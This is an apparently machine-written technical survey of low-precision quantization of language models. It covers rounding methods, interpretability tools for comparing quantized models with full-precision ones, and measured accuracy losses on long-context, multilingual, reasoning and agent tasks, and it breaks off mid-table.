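# Interpretability tools for quantized models and the reliability of low-precision deployment

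## Quantization and the tools for looking inside a quantized model

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits than the network used during training. Most of these numbers are weights, the values learned in training that the network multiplies its inputs by. A language model usually has 16 bits per weight after training, and this version counts as the full-precision model. A quantized copy has 8, 4 or sometimes 2 bits per weight. The copy uses less memory, so it can fit on a phone, a laptop or a single inexpensive processor, and it often runs faster, but nearly every weight differs slightly from the original.

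Developers mostly judge quantized models by benchmark scores, but two models can reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a network, have therefore begun to examine quantized models. They want to know whether a quantized model still computes in the same way as the original, and whether the answer can help people decide when to rely on it.

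### Why people quantize

A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB for the weights alone at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 8 GB at 8 bits, and 4 GB at 4 bits. *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives roughly 15 GB at 16 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta of about this size. The 16-bit figures differ mostly because many tools report binary gigabytes, and 16 billion bytes is 14.9 of those.

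A quantized file must also store a scale for each block of weights, which is the number that turns the block's small stored integers back into weights of the right size. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) calculates that one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. For 8 billion weights, that is half a gigabyte, so the 4-bit model takes 4.5 GB. If the scales are also quantized, the overhead falls to 0.127 bits per weight, or about 0.13 GB.

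Real file sizes differ further from the round numbers. Quantizers often leave normalization layers and embedding tables (which turn words into vectors) in full precision because these parts are more sensitive, as *Algebraic Integer Quantization for Machine Learning Applications* (2026) notes. Fayyaz reports a 46 percent reduction for an 8-bit Llama build, slightly less than half. A running model also needs room for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier words so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

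Quantization also makes language models faster. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which is why storing weights in 3 or 4 bits has become standard practice, according to *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026). In *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues (2025) cite speeds of 136 tokens per second at 16 bits, 159 at 8 bits and 212 at 4 bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a data-centre processor. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the memory for weights to a quarter but raised speed by only about 56 percent.

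Quantization is almost unavoidable on the smallest devices. Microcontrollers often have a few hundred kilobytes of memory, and *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-bit integer multiply-and-add uses about a twentieth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point one.

### Rounding, and what an outlier does to it

The simplest quantization method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest value on an evenly spaced grid. In the version that Rakka and colleagues give, a group of weights $w$ at bit width $b$ gets a step size $S$, which is also its scale:

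$$S = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\tfrac{w}{S}\right)\right), \qquad \hat{w} = S \cdot q$$

The file stores the integer codes $q$ and the scale $S$, and the network computes with the restored weights $\hat{w}$. The clamp replaces any code outside the allowed range, here $-(2^{b-1}-1)$ to $2^{b-1}-1$, with the nearest endpoint. With $b = 4$ bits, the largest code is 7, so the grid has fifteen values, from $-7S$ to $7S$.

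If a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.21, 0.04 and 0.33, the largest is 0.70, so the step is 0.70/7 = 0.1. Adding a fifth weight of 7.0 increases the step to 7.0/7 = 1.0 for every weight in the group.

| Original weight | Code at step 0.1 | Restored weight | Code at step 1.0 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.0 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
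| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.0 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 7.0 |

On the fine grid, rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05. On the wide grid, three of the four small weights round to zero and the fourth is off by 0.30. If the weights −0.21, 0.04 and 0.33 each receive an input of 1 and the others receive 0, the original neuron outputs 0.16 and the neuron on the fine grid outputs 0.10. The neuron on the wide grid outputs exactly 0, so it no longer responds to that input, even though its largest weight is unchanged.

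Two remedies follow from the formula. One is to narrow the range and let the clamp reduce the outlier, choosing the cutoff that minimizes the total squared error. This preserves precision for the small weights but can badly distort the large one. The other is to use smaller blocks. If 7.0 is in a different block from the four small weights, their step returns to 0.1. Smaller blocks limit the outlier's effect to fewer weights but need more scales, which account for the half bit in the memory calculation.

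Outliers also occur in activations, the values a network computes while processing an input, where they do more harm. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that once models reach about 6.7 billion parameters, every layer has a few features with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. At that size, a single text sequence produced some 150,000 outlier values, all within six feature dimensions. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing as many random features raised it by about 0.1 percent. The model depends on the same values that distort the quantization grid, so cutting them off is a poor option.

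In the same paper, plain 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half the size under the same rounding.

### Methods that lose less than simple rounding

Most methods quantize a model after it has been trained, an approach called post-training quantization. Several of them run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to see which weights matter. This is unrelated to confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

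GPTQ rounds a weight matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the rounding error. As described in *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), the method aims to choose quantized weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise $\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the calibration data. Suppose two of the weights above, 0.04 and 0.33, always receive equal inputs, so that only their sum, 0.37, matters. Simple rounding gives 0 and 0.30, an error of 0.07. If the 0.04 lost in the first rounding is added to the second weight, that weight becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.40, which reduces the error to 0.03. The output is closer to the original even though the second weight is further from its original value. Frantar and colleagues quantized models of 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on one processor, at a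 level of compression where simple rounding no longer preserved accuracy.

*OneComp* (2026) points out that two quantized matrices can be equally close to the original matrix but distort the layer's output by very different amounts. The distance between weights is therefore weak evidence about whether a quantized model still computes the same thing as the original.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the 0.1 to 1 percent of weight channels that matter far more than the others. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, identify these channels by the size of the activations that pass through them. The method multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged but reduces the rounding error. For example, plain rounding turns a weight of 0.04 into 0. If the weight is first doubled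 to 0.08, it rounds to 0.1 and counts as 0.05 after the division. Too large a factor, however, widens the rounding step for the other weights. In a 3-bit test on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, simple rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the top 1 percent of channels lowered it to 11.92, while a factor of four gave 12.36. Lin and colleagues also argue that GPTQ can fit its calibration sample too closely and lose ability on other kinds of text. If so, two 4-bit builds of the same model can also differ because of the calibration data used.

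NF4 changes the grid instead. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so an evenly spaced grid puts many of its values where few weights lie. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and colleagues place the sixteen values of a 4-bit code at the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each value represents about the same number of weights. The spacing is finest near zero, and one of the values is exactly zero.

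Mixed 8-bit methods handle the activation outliers by keeping them in higher precision. LLM.int8() multiplies the feature dimensions with very large values, about 0.1 percent of all dimensions, in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits. In the 13-billion-parameter test, this brought perplexity back to 12.45, the same as the unquantized model.

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights, and often the activations, during each forward pass of training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. The software also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights and applies the updates to that copy, since most updates are too small to move a weight from one rounded value to the next. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would get no signal through it. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes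 the usual solution, the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding in the backward pass as if it had changed nothing.

Quantization-aware training takes more compute than post-training methods, but developers now use it in ordinary releases. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that about 5,000 training steps with the original model's probabilities as targets cut the rise in perplexity from 4-bit storage by 54 percent. Lacombe and Sanseviero's *Gemma 4 QAT models* (2026) announced similar versions of the next generation for phones and laptops. Moonshot AI also used the method for the much larger *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from its first fine-tuning stage onward.

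These methods differ in which numbers they round. Weight-only methods, such as GPTQ, AWQ and NF4, compress the stored weights and leave the activations in 16 bits, which is usually labeled W4A16 when the weights have 4 bits. Weight-and-activation quantization, as in W8A8, rounds both, which saves computation as well as memory. It is harder because, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains, activations change with every input and token and vary strongly from layer to layer, whereas weights are fixed, so a method can take longer to round them. *SliderQuant* (2026) also links the larger savings to greater sensitivity to error. A model labeled "4-bit" may still keep some of its weights at higher precision. According to *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a third-party conversion of Kimi K3, the model's 4-bit weights are all in its expert modules, which each handle a share of the tokens, while the attention layers keep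 more bits.

Weight-only quantized models are easier to inspect because their activations are still ordinary 16-bit numbers, which existing tools can read and change directly.

### The parts of a transformer that researchers measure

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds that result back to it. A layer with quantized weights adds a slightly wrong result because of rounding error, and the input to every later layer includes that error.

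Attention heads, one of the two main components of each layer, move information between tokens. A head assigns every earlier token a share of its attention and copies information from them in proportion. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how quantized models recall facts. It measures how concentrated these shares are with the normalized entropy $H(A)/\log_2(t+1)$, where $A$ is the list of shares and $t+1$ is the number of tokens the head can look at. The entropy is 0 when the head looks at only one token and 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. Because a head can concentrate its attention on the wrong tokens, the paper also measures how far the shares have drifted from those of the same head in the original model.

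The feed-forward part of the layer works on one token at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to certain patterns in the residual stream by adding its own contribution. In Llama-type models a gate controls each neuron. A clearly positive gate input opens it and a negative one nearly shuts it, so a simple test for quantization damage is to count how many gate inputs change sign. Zhou and colleagues combine this test with a measure of how much the most active 1 percent of neurons overlap between the original and quantized models. They express the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 80 score only 80/120, or 0.67.

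The model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities. A small rounding error changes the top-ranked token only when another token's score is close. For example, an error of 0.2 in the wrong direction would reverse a lead of 0.1 but not a lead of 5. When the model generates text, however, one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

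### Tools that read internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records the residual stream at some layer, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe does well on new statements, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

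Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that nobody chose in advance. An SAE is a separately trained network that encodes an activation vector as a few active features out of a very large number, then reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. They usually train an SAE on the full-precision model, so using it on a quantized copy assumes that rounding preserves the features.

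The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream $h^{(l)}$ at a middle layer $l$, as if that layer were the last, which gives the logits $W_U h^{(l)}$. Repeating this at every layer produces a curve that shows how the correct answer rises in rank. Zhou and colleagues plot these curves for the same question at different bit widths. The curves require some caution in early layers, because their output feeds into later layers and may not be in a form the unembedding can decode.

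### Tools that compare two models' states

Researchers compare a quantized model with its original by running both on the same text and recording the same internal values. For a single neuron, the natural measure is the correlation between its activations in the two models over many inputs. A correlation near 1 means that the neuron responds to nearly the same inputs in both models. Uniform scaling doesn't affect correlation, so a neuron whose activations are halved on every input still has a correlation of 1.

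For whole layers researchers use measures of representational similarity. The commonest in this literature is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when both models place the inputs in the same arrangement relative to one another, and near 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common. Rotating the activations of one model does not change it.

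That insensitivity to rotation is useful for some quantized models. Some quantization methods, including QuaRot, rotate vectors before rounding them to spread outliers over many dimensions. In an example from Rakka and colleagues, rotating the vector (1, 10) by 45 degrees gives about (7.8, 6.4), which removes the extreme value. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but its residual stream uses different coordinates. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison of the two would wrongly indicate severe damage, and a probe fitted to the original would need the same rotation to work.

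High similarity scores also need care, because large values dominate them. One example is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. In a vector of 4,096 numbers where six are 20 times as large as the rest, roughly the pattern in *LLM.int8()*, those six make up about 37 percent of the squared length. If a quantized model reproduced them perfectly but every other number was unrelated to the original, the cosine similarity would still be around 0.37, while two unrelated vectors score near zero. Averaging over inputs also hides the few close decisions where a small error changes the answer.

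### Tools that intervene

Intervention tests what the output depends on. In ablation, a researcher switches off a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and measures how the output changes. If the probability of the right token drops sharply, the output depended on that component. However, zeroed activations may never occur in ordinary use, so part of the drop can come from the unusual values rather than the loss of the component.

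Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Patching from the original model into its quantized version tests whether restoring an activation repairs the output. Zhou and colleagues take the residual stream at one layer and one token from the 16-bit model, insert it at the same place in the quantized model, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If it rises a lot, the computation downstream of that point can still use a clean signal, and the damage lies upstream. If it doesn't rise, the downstream computation may be broken, or the patched position may not carry the information the answer needs. Repeating the patch at every layer and token helps distinguish these two cases.

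Attribution scores each input word or internal component by its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods use gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change, so they do not need a separate experiment for every component. Gradients can still be computed through a model when only its weights are quantized, and QLoRA relies on this to fine-tune 4-bit models. When a model also rounds its activations, the rounding step has a zero derivative, as in quantization-aware training, and the attribution scores depend on the approximation the software substitutes for that derivative.

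Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream. A common method computes the vector $v$ by taking the average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not. While the model runs, $v$ is scaled by a strength $\alpha$ and added to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. If a vector computed on the original model has the same effect on the quantized copy, the corresponding direction still influences the behaviour there. A failure is harder to interpret, because a slightly different strength might have worked.

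### Simulated rounding and deployed code

Many studies of quantized models simulate the low-bit code that users run instead of running it, a practice usually called fake quantization. The software rounds each value to one that the low-bit format allows, then immediately converts it back to a 16-bit or 32-bit number. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is typical. Most of its comparisons use simulated rounding, and only one 8-bit configuration runs on the chip's native integer operations.

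Researchers simulate quantization largely because it is convenient. Otherwise, every bit width and format would need its own optimised code, and the code that exists is not always fast. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, defends simulation because available 4-bit routines can run slower than the uncompressed model, and because it is useful to know how accurate quantized models are before hardware support spreads.

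Researchers disagree about how much simulation misses. *Algebraic Integer Quantization for Machine Learning Applications* holds that simulation faithfully reproduces the numerical effects of low-bit inference, and that a format should pass this test before anyone builds hardware for it. Song and colleagues point out that the registers that add up products can overflow in a deployed model even though its simulation was accurate. The largest product of two 8-bit codes is 127 × 127 = 16,129, and a 16-bit register holds at most 32,767, so it can hold the sum of two such products but overflows at the third. A floating-point simulation has no such limit and would not show the overflow. Many systems avoid the problem with 32-bit registers, but there are reasons to use smaller ones on small devices.

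How closely a simulation matches the deployed model depends on the kind of quantization. Deployed weight-only models usually convert their weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so a simulation does almost the same thing, and the remaining differences come from details such as the order of additions. For models that compute in integers, the gap is worth measuring. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a study of quantization for cryptographically verifiable inference, does this by running the same quantized numbers through integer arithmetic and through simulation. It separates the quantization error, which both share, from the extra error due to the simulation. *QATFactory* (2026), a training framework, ties each simulation to both a number format and the program that will later run the model, such as vLLM or llama.cpp. An interpretability result from simulated rounding is therefore good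 evidence about the effect of the quantization grid, but weaker evidence about a particular build (one compressed file made with one method and one set of settings) on a particular device.

### The need for a reference model

Correlation, CKA and patching between models all require activations from the full-precision original, the reference model. The people who most need a quantized model often cannot run the reference model. For an 8-billion-parameter original and its 4-bit copy, the weights alone take 16 + 4.5 = 20.5 GB, and a laptop that holds the copy comfortably may have only 8 GB of memory.

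One can run the two models one after the other and save the reference activations in between, but these take up a lot of storage. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers produces 262,144 bytes per token at 16 bits, so a million tokens fill about 262 GB. Somebody with larger hardware still has to produce the activations. In practice, a research group or the publisher of the build can make the comparison, and the user has to trust that the file on their device is the one that was compared.

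Probes, the logit lens, ablation and steering run on the quantized model alone. They can show that a fact is readable at layer 20 or that an attention head affects the output. Without the full-precision model for comparison, they cannot show whether quantization caused an odd result or the original model would have produced it too.

Very large models make the problem worse, because 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits take up 5.6 TB. For a model like Kimi K3, the right reference is also unclear. Its developers trained it to work after rounding, and the high-precision weights behind the rounded ones served mainly to accumulate updates. The checkpoint from before quantization-aware training could serve as the reference, but it would differ from the quantized model in training as well as precision, and comparing them would not separate the two effects.

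## Task performance of low-precision models in use

In November 2026 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies hosting a model, compared Qwen3.8-27B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and detected no difference in task success. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights. According to the guide *Qwen3.8* by Unsloth, which publishes compressed builds, the model needs 56 GB of memory at 16 bits but only 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits, which a single high-end gaming graphics card can provide.

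Other tests also mostly show a small loss at 4 bits. The software company Quesma tested Unsloth's builds of the same model and found that the 4-bit build matched the 16-bit one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model solves by typing commands. The 1-bit build scored close to chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the older Llama 3.1 family. Models in an 8-bit floating-point format lost almost no accuracy, well-tuned 8-bit integer models lost 1 to 3 percent, and models with 4-bit weights did about as well as the 8-bit integer ones.

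Output tests like these are fairly easy to run, and they measure what users care about. Inspecting a quantized model's internals is worth the effort only if it reveals something these tests would miss or find later.

### How small a loss a test can detect

A finding of no difference rules out only losses that are large enough for the test to notice. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give an upper bound on the smallest difference in accuracy that a paired test, in which both models attempt the same tasks, can reliably detect:

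$$\delta^{*} \leq (z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\rho_d/m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks and $\rho_d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. The two $z$ values depend on how many false alarms and misses the tester will accept. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of catching a real difference, they add up to 2.8.

If two models disagree on 10 percent of 240 tasks, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(0.10/240) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. At 20 percent disagreement, this rises to 8.1 points. Detecting a loss of one point at 10 percent disagreement would take 7,840 tasks. A test with a few hundred tasks can therefore rule out a collapse at 4 bits, but it could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

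Tests of hosted models also mix the effect of bit width with everything else a host does differently. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces OpenRouter's scores for about thirty hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, all nominally serving the same weights. The developer's own service scored 90.2 percent on GPQA Diamond and 81.3 percent on a test of tool use, while DigitalOcean scored 75.3 and 58.4 percent. Hosts choose their own precision, but they also write their own software for parsing the model's tool calls, so these scores can't show how much of the gap comes from quantization.

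### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After quantization, five of those 80 answers become wrong, and five of the other 20 become right.

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 75 | 5 |
| **Original wrong** | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is 80 percent both times, but the quantized model has lost 5 of the 80 correct answers that a user could previously rely on. Dutta and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure called flips, which counts answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate in this example is 10 percent. This rate is $\rho_d$ in the formula above, so a higher flip rate makes a real change in accuracy harder to detect.

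*Gemma-4-26B-A4B FP8*, a model card on Hugging Face, compares the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of this Google model on 270 tasks. Both versions passed 81.5 percent. They both passed 213 tasks and both failed 34, each passed seven that the other failed, and the scoring program skipped the remaining nine. By the formula, with 14 disagreements in 261 scored tasks, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 4 percentage points, so the 8-bit version could still be slightly worse despite the equal scores.

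Flips, or answers that change when a model is quantized, matter most to people who tested the original model on questions they care about. A clinic that checked 50 answers from the full-precision model would need to check them again after compressing it, even if both versions scored the same on benchmarks.

### Long inputs, other languages and long reasoning

Quantization also degrades performance on some tasks more than others, which average scores don't show. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on 9,700 examples with either inputs of at least 64,000 tokens or long answers. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percent on average, but at 4 bits, losses reached 59 percent on some long-input tasks.

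The loss in performance varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost 32 percent of its performance on one task when quantized to the NF4 format, while Qwen 2.5 72B lost little in the same format. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a good result on short questions is poor evidence of how well a model will process whole contracts or patient files.

Mekala and colleagues also found that the losses tended to be larger when the input was not in English. This fits Marchisio and colleagues (2024), *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, who found that performance fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. In Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7 percent, while human judges reading answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0 percent. Automatic scoring can also miss other faults in free text. Ferrara (2026), in *The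 Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, found that compressed models that passed multiple-choice bias tests gave biased answers to open-ended questions.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, so there are many more points at which a rounding error can change the result. Sometimes the model never reaches an answer. In *Gemma-4-26B-A4B FP8*, the 8-bit version lost 6.7 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks because it got stuck in repetitive loops and ran out of time. One problem asked for the sum of 3/10 and 3/1000, and the model repeated itself without ever writing 0.303. The evidence is thin, since each benchmark had only 30 problems and a 6.7-point loss amounts to two of them. But a 4-bit Mistral model also loses accuracy on arithmetic problems.

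Longer reasoning also costs money. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, from the newsletter collectgarbage, compared hosts of GLM 5.2, which its developer released at 8 bits and other companies compressed to 4. The 4-bit copies used 6 percent more tokens per problem, and some answers ran until they hit the length limit, with customers paying for the extra tokens. One host was 40 percent more expensive despite having the same listed price. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer had trained for 4-bit use, behaved much more consistently across hosts.

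At very low precision, extra reasoning may not help. Quesma found that the 1-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B did worse on GPQA Diamond when it reasoned for longer.

### Agents that make more mistakes but finish as many tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another model plays the customer. They compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions in ten combinations of model and subject area, with 456 conversations for each version. The share of tasks solved did not differ significantly between the two versions in any of the ten combinations.

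Gemma-4-31B solved almost as many of the telecom tasks at 4 bits (65.4 percent) as at 16 bits (66.7 percent), but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 percent at 16 bits to 38.3 percent at 4 bits.

The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, which gave the 4-bit agent time to recover. Jang and colleagues rescored the logs, counting a task as solved only if the agent had succeeded with at most two failed calls. The gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They did not rerun the conversations under the stricter limit, so 16.7 is a projection. Still, many real systems allow fewer errors than the benchmark, and some actions, such as cancelling an order, may be impossible to undo.

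Nearly all of the additional mistakes were ones the 16-bit original already made. Of the 1,646 calls to missing tools at 4 bits, only three named a tool that the 16-bit agent never tried to use. Most of the names belonged to real tools on the customer's side, such as the airplane-mode switch on the customer's phone. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding mostly changes the model's choice between nearly tied tokens, which leads to errors it was already close to making. They could not check this directly because they had no record of the token probabilities.

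If they are right, a model that rarely makes such mistakes at 16 bits should be fairly safe at 4. Qwen-3.6-27B fits the pattern, since its rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.47 percent. A high rate at 16 bits is harder to interpret. A second Gemma model started at 19.3 percent, almost the same as the first, but rose to only about 23 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Anyone who keeps logs can detect this kind of damage by counting failed calls. In this case, a simple change also repaired it. When Jang and colleagues had the software repeat the list of available tools after every failed call, calls to missing tools fell to 2.9 percent at 4 bits and the agent solved 71.3 percent of its tasks. Internal analysis would add something if it could predict, before deployment, which of two Gemma models will deteriorate.

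### Different answers from the same model

Agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. Servers therefore keep the key-value cache for the part they have already seen, a technique called prefix caching. This can change the output because computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions can differ between stored and recomputed results. If a computer rounded to whole numbers, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 1001.

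*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often such differences change what an agent does. The experiment used 80 tool-use tasks and always took the model's top-ranked token, which removed deliberate randomness. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the recomputed run in 36.2 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 75.0 percent at 4 bits.

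Those two figures come from a single task order. Averaged over ten random orders, the share was 37.4 percent at 16 bits, 59.5 percent at 8, 82.5 percent at 4 and 77.1 percent at 3. Quantization therefore increased an instability that was already present at 16 bits.

Repeated runs with caching on also differed from each other, in 20.0 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 77.5 percent at 4 bits. Most of these differences came from a second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model. With this second cache off, two runs of the 4-bit model differed in only one of 80 tasks.

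The token scores that Patodiya recorded help explain the amplification. Caching disturbed the scores more in the quantized models, typically changing the top token's lead by 0.16 logits at 4 bits, compared with 0.028 at 16 bits. Close decisions were hardly more common in the quantized models. At 4 bits, two of the three tokens that led by less than 0.01 logits changed, but none of the 8,038 that led by more than 3 did.

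Most of the extra disturbance came from the code that runs 4-bit models, and the rounded weights contributed little. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit code, the share of tasks that differed fell from 81.9 to 33.4 percent, about the same as for the original model. The converted file is close to what researchers run when they simulate quantization, so a simulation would have missed most of the effect. On the graphics card in this test, llama.cpp also rounds activations to 8 bits before it multiplies them by quantized weights, although people usually call such files weight-only.

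Caching often changes a model's output without making it worse. On 500 school mathematics problems at 4 bits, it changed the text of 227 answers (45.4 percent), but only 12 changed between right and wrong. Nine of these were right only with caching and three only without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear whether the changes do harm on the agent tasks, because models of this size solved so few of them.

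Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, tested the consequences for agents more directly, using simulated quantization. They ran a 4-bit Qwen3 agent until the first step at which the 16-bit model would have used a tool differently. They then continued the task twice from that step, once with the 4-bit model's action and once with the 16-bit model's, with the 4-bit model handling all later steps. Across four 4-bit setups, substituting the 16-bit model's action changed the outcome in 15.5 to 20.9 percent of runs, but it turned about as many successes into failures as failures into successes. On 34 new telecom tasks, it caused more failures than it prevented.

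Replacing an action with one from a second 4-bit build, made with a different sample of calibration data, changed about as many outcomes as replacing it with one from the 16-bit model. Even reversing the order of the items in a tool call changed some outcomes, although the tool did the same thing. Disagreement with the reference model is therefore weak evidence of harm. Low internal similarity is weak evidence too, because both measure how far two models differ and not which one does better.

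At lower precision, the 16-bit model had a clear advantage in some setups. Lyu and colleagues rounded Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with the simplest method. When the 16-bit model took over from the first step where the two models differed, success rose by 18.4 points. When it supplied only that one action, success barely changed, so correcting a single bad decision would not fix the 3-bit model's problem.

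### Testing with limited hardware

People can test a compressed model's answers on their own machines, even without the reference model. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* is a well-documented example. It reports how three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, run on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, performed on 138 custom checks with known answers. The checks covered everyday tasks such as extracting data from sentences, writing small functions and reading screenshots.

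This kind of test shows which tasks a build can handle. All three models passed nearly every check on tool calls and data extraction, but the smallest failed at least half of its checks on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The two larger models never attempted 51 of the checks because other programs had left the laptop with only 6 to 11 GB of free memory by the later tests.

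The largest of the three models has 26 billion weights and would need 52 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than the laptop has. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on ten programming tasks fell from ten to five, and the tasks took 14 minutes instead of 51 seconds. This might be the same kind of runaway reasoning that appeared in the quantized models above, or the 16-bit original might do it too. Testing the original would require renting a larger machine.

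Memory for long inputs is another limit. The 4-bit weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 17 GB, so they fit easily on a 32 GB graphics card. But in Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, the model took roughly 30 minutes to produce its first token at long context lengths on such a card with llama.cpp. Few owners would repeat such a slow test a hundred times, although 4-bit models have shown some of their largest losses on long inputs.

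Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* describes a machine that a South Carolina trial lawyer uses to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the office, so that client documents never leave the office. The model's expert modules would take about 269 GiB at their official 4-bit precision, but the eight graphics cards hold only 256 GiB. The lawyer therefore stores every expert at 2 bits and upgrades the most frequently used 38.7 percent, which handle about 80 percent of the work, to 4 bits.

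The choice of experts is based on four kinds of text, including the firm's own legal traffic. A test on typical documents will mostly use the 4-bit experts and could find no problems. The model may rely more on the 2-bit experts for unusual documents, so the lawyer would need to test those separately.

### A large quantized model or a small full-precision one

Someone with 18 GB of memory for weights could use either a 4-bit model with about 30 billion weights or a 16-bit model with 9 billion. Jang and colleagues' telecom tests happened to include almost this comparison, with two sizes of Qwen-3.5. The memory figures below are estimates for the weights alone.

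| Model | Memory for weights | Tasks solved | Calls to missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, 16-bit | 54 GB | 98.2% | 0.26% |
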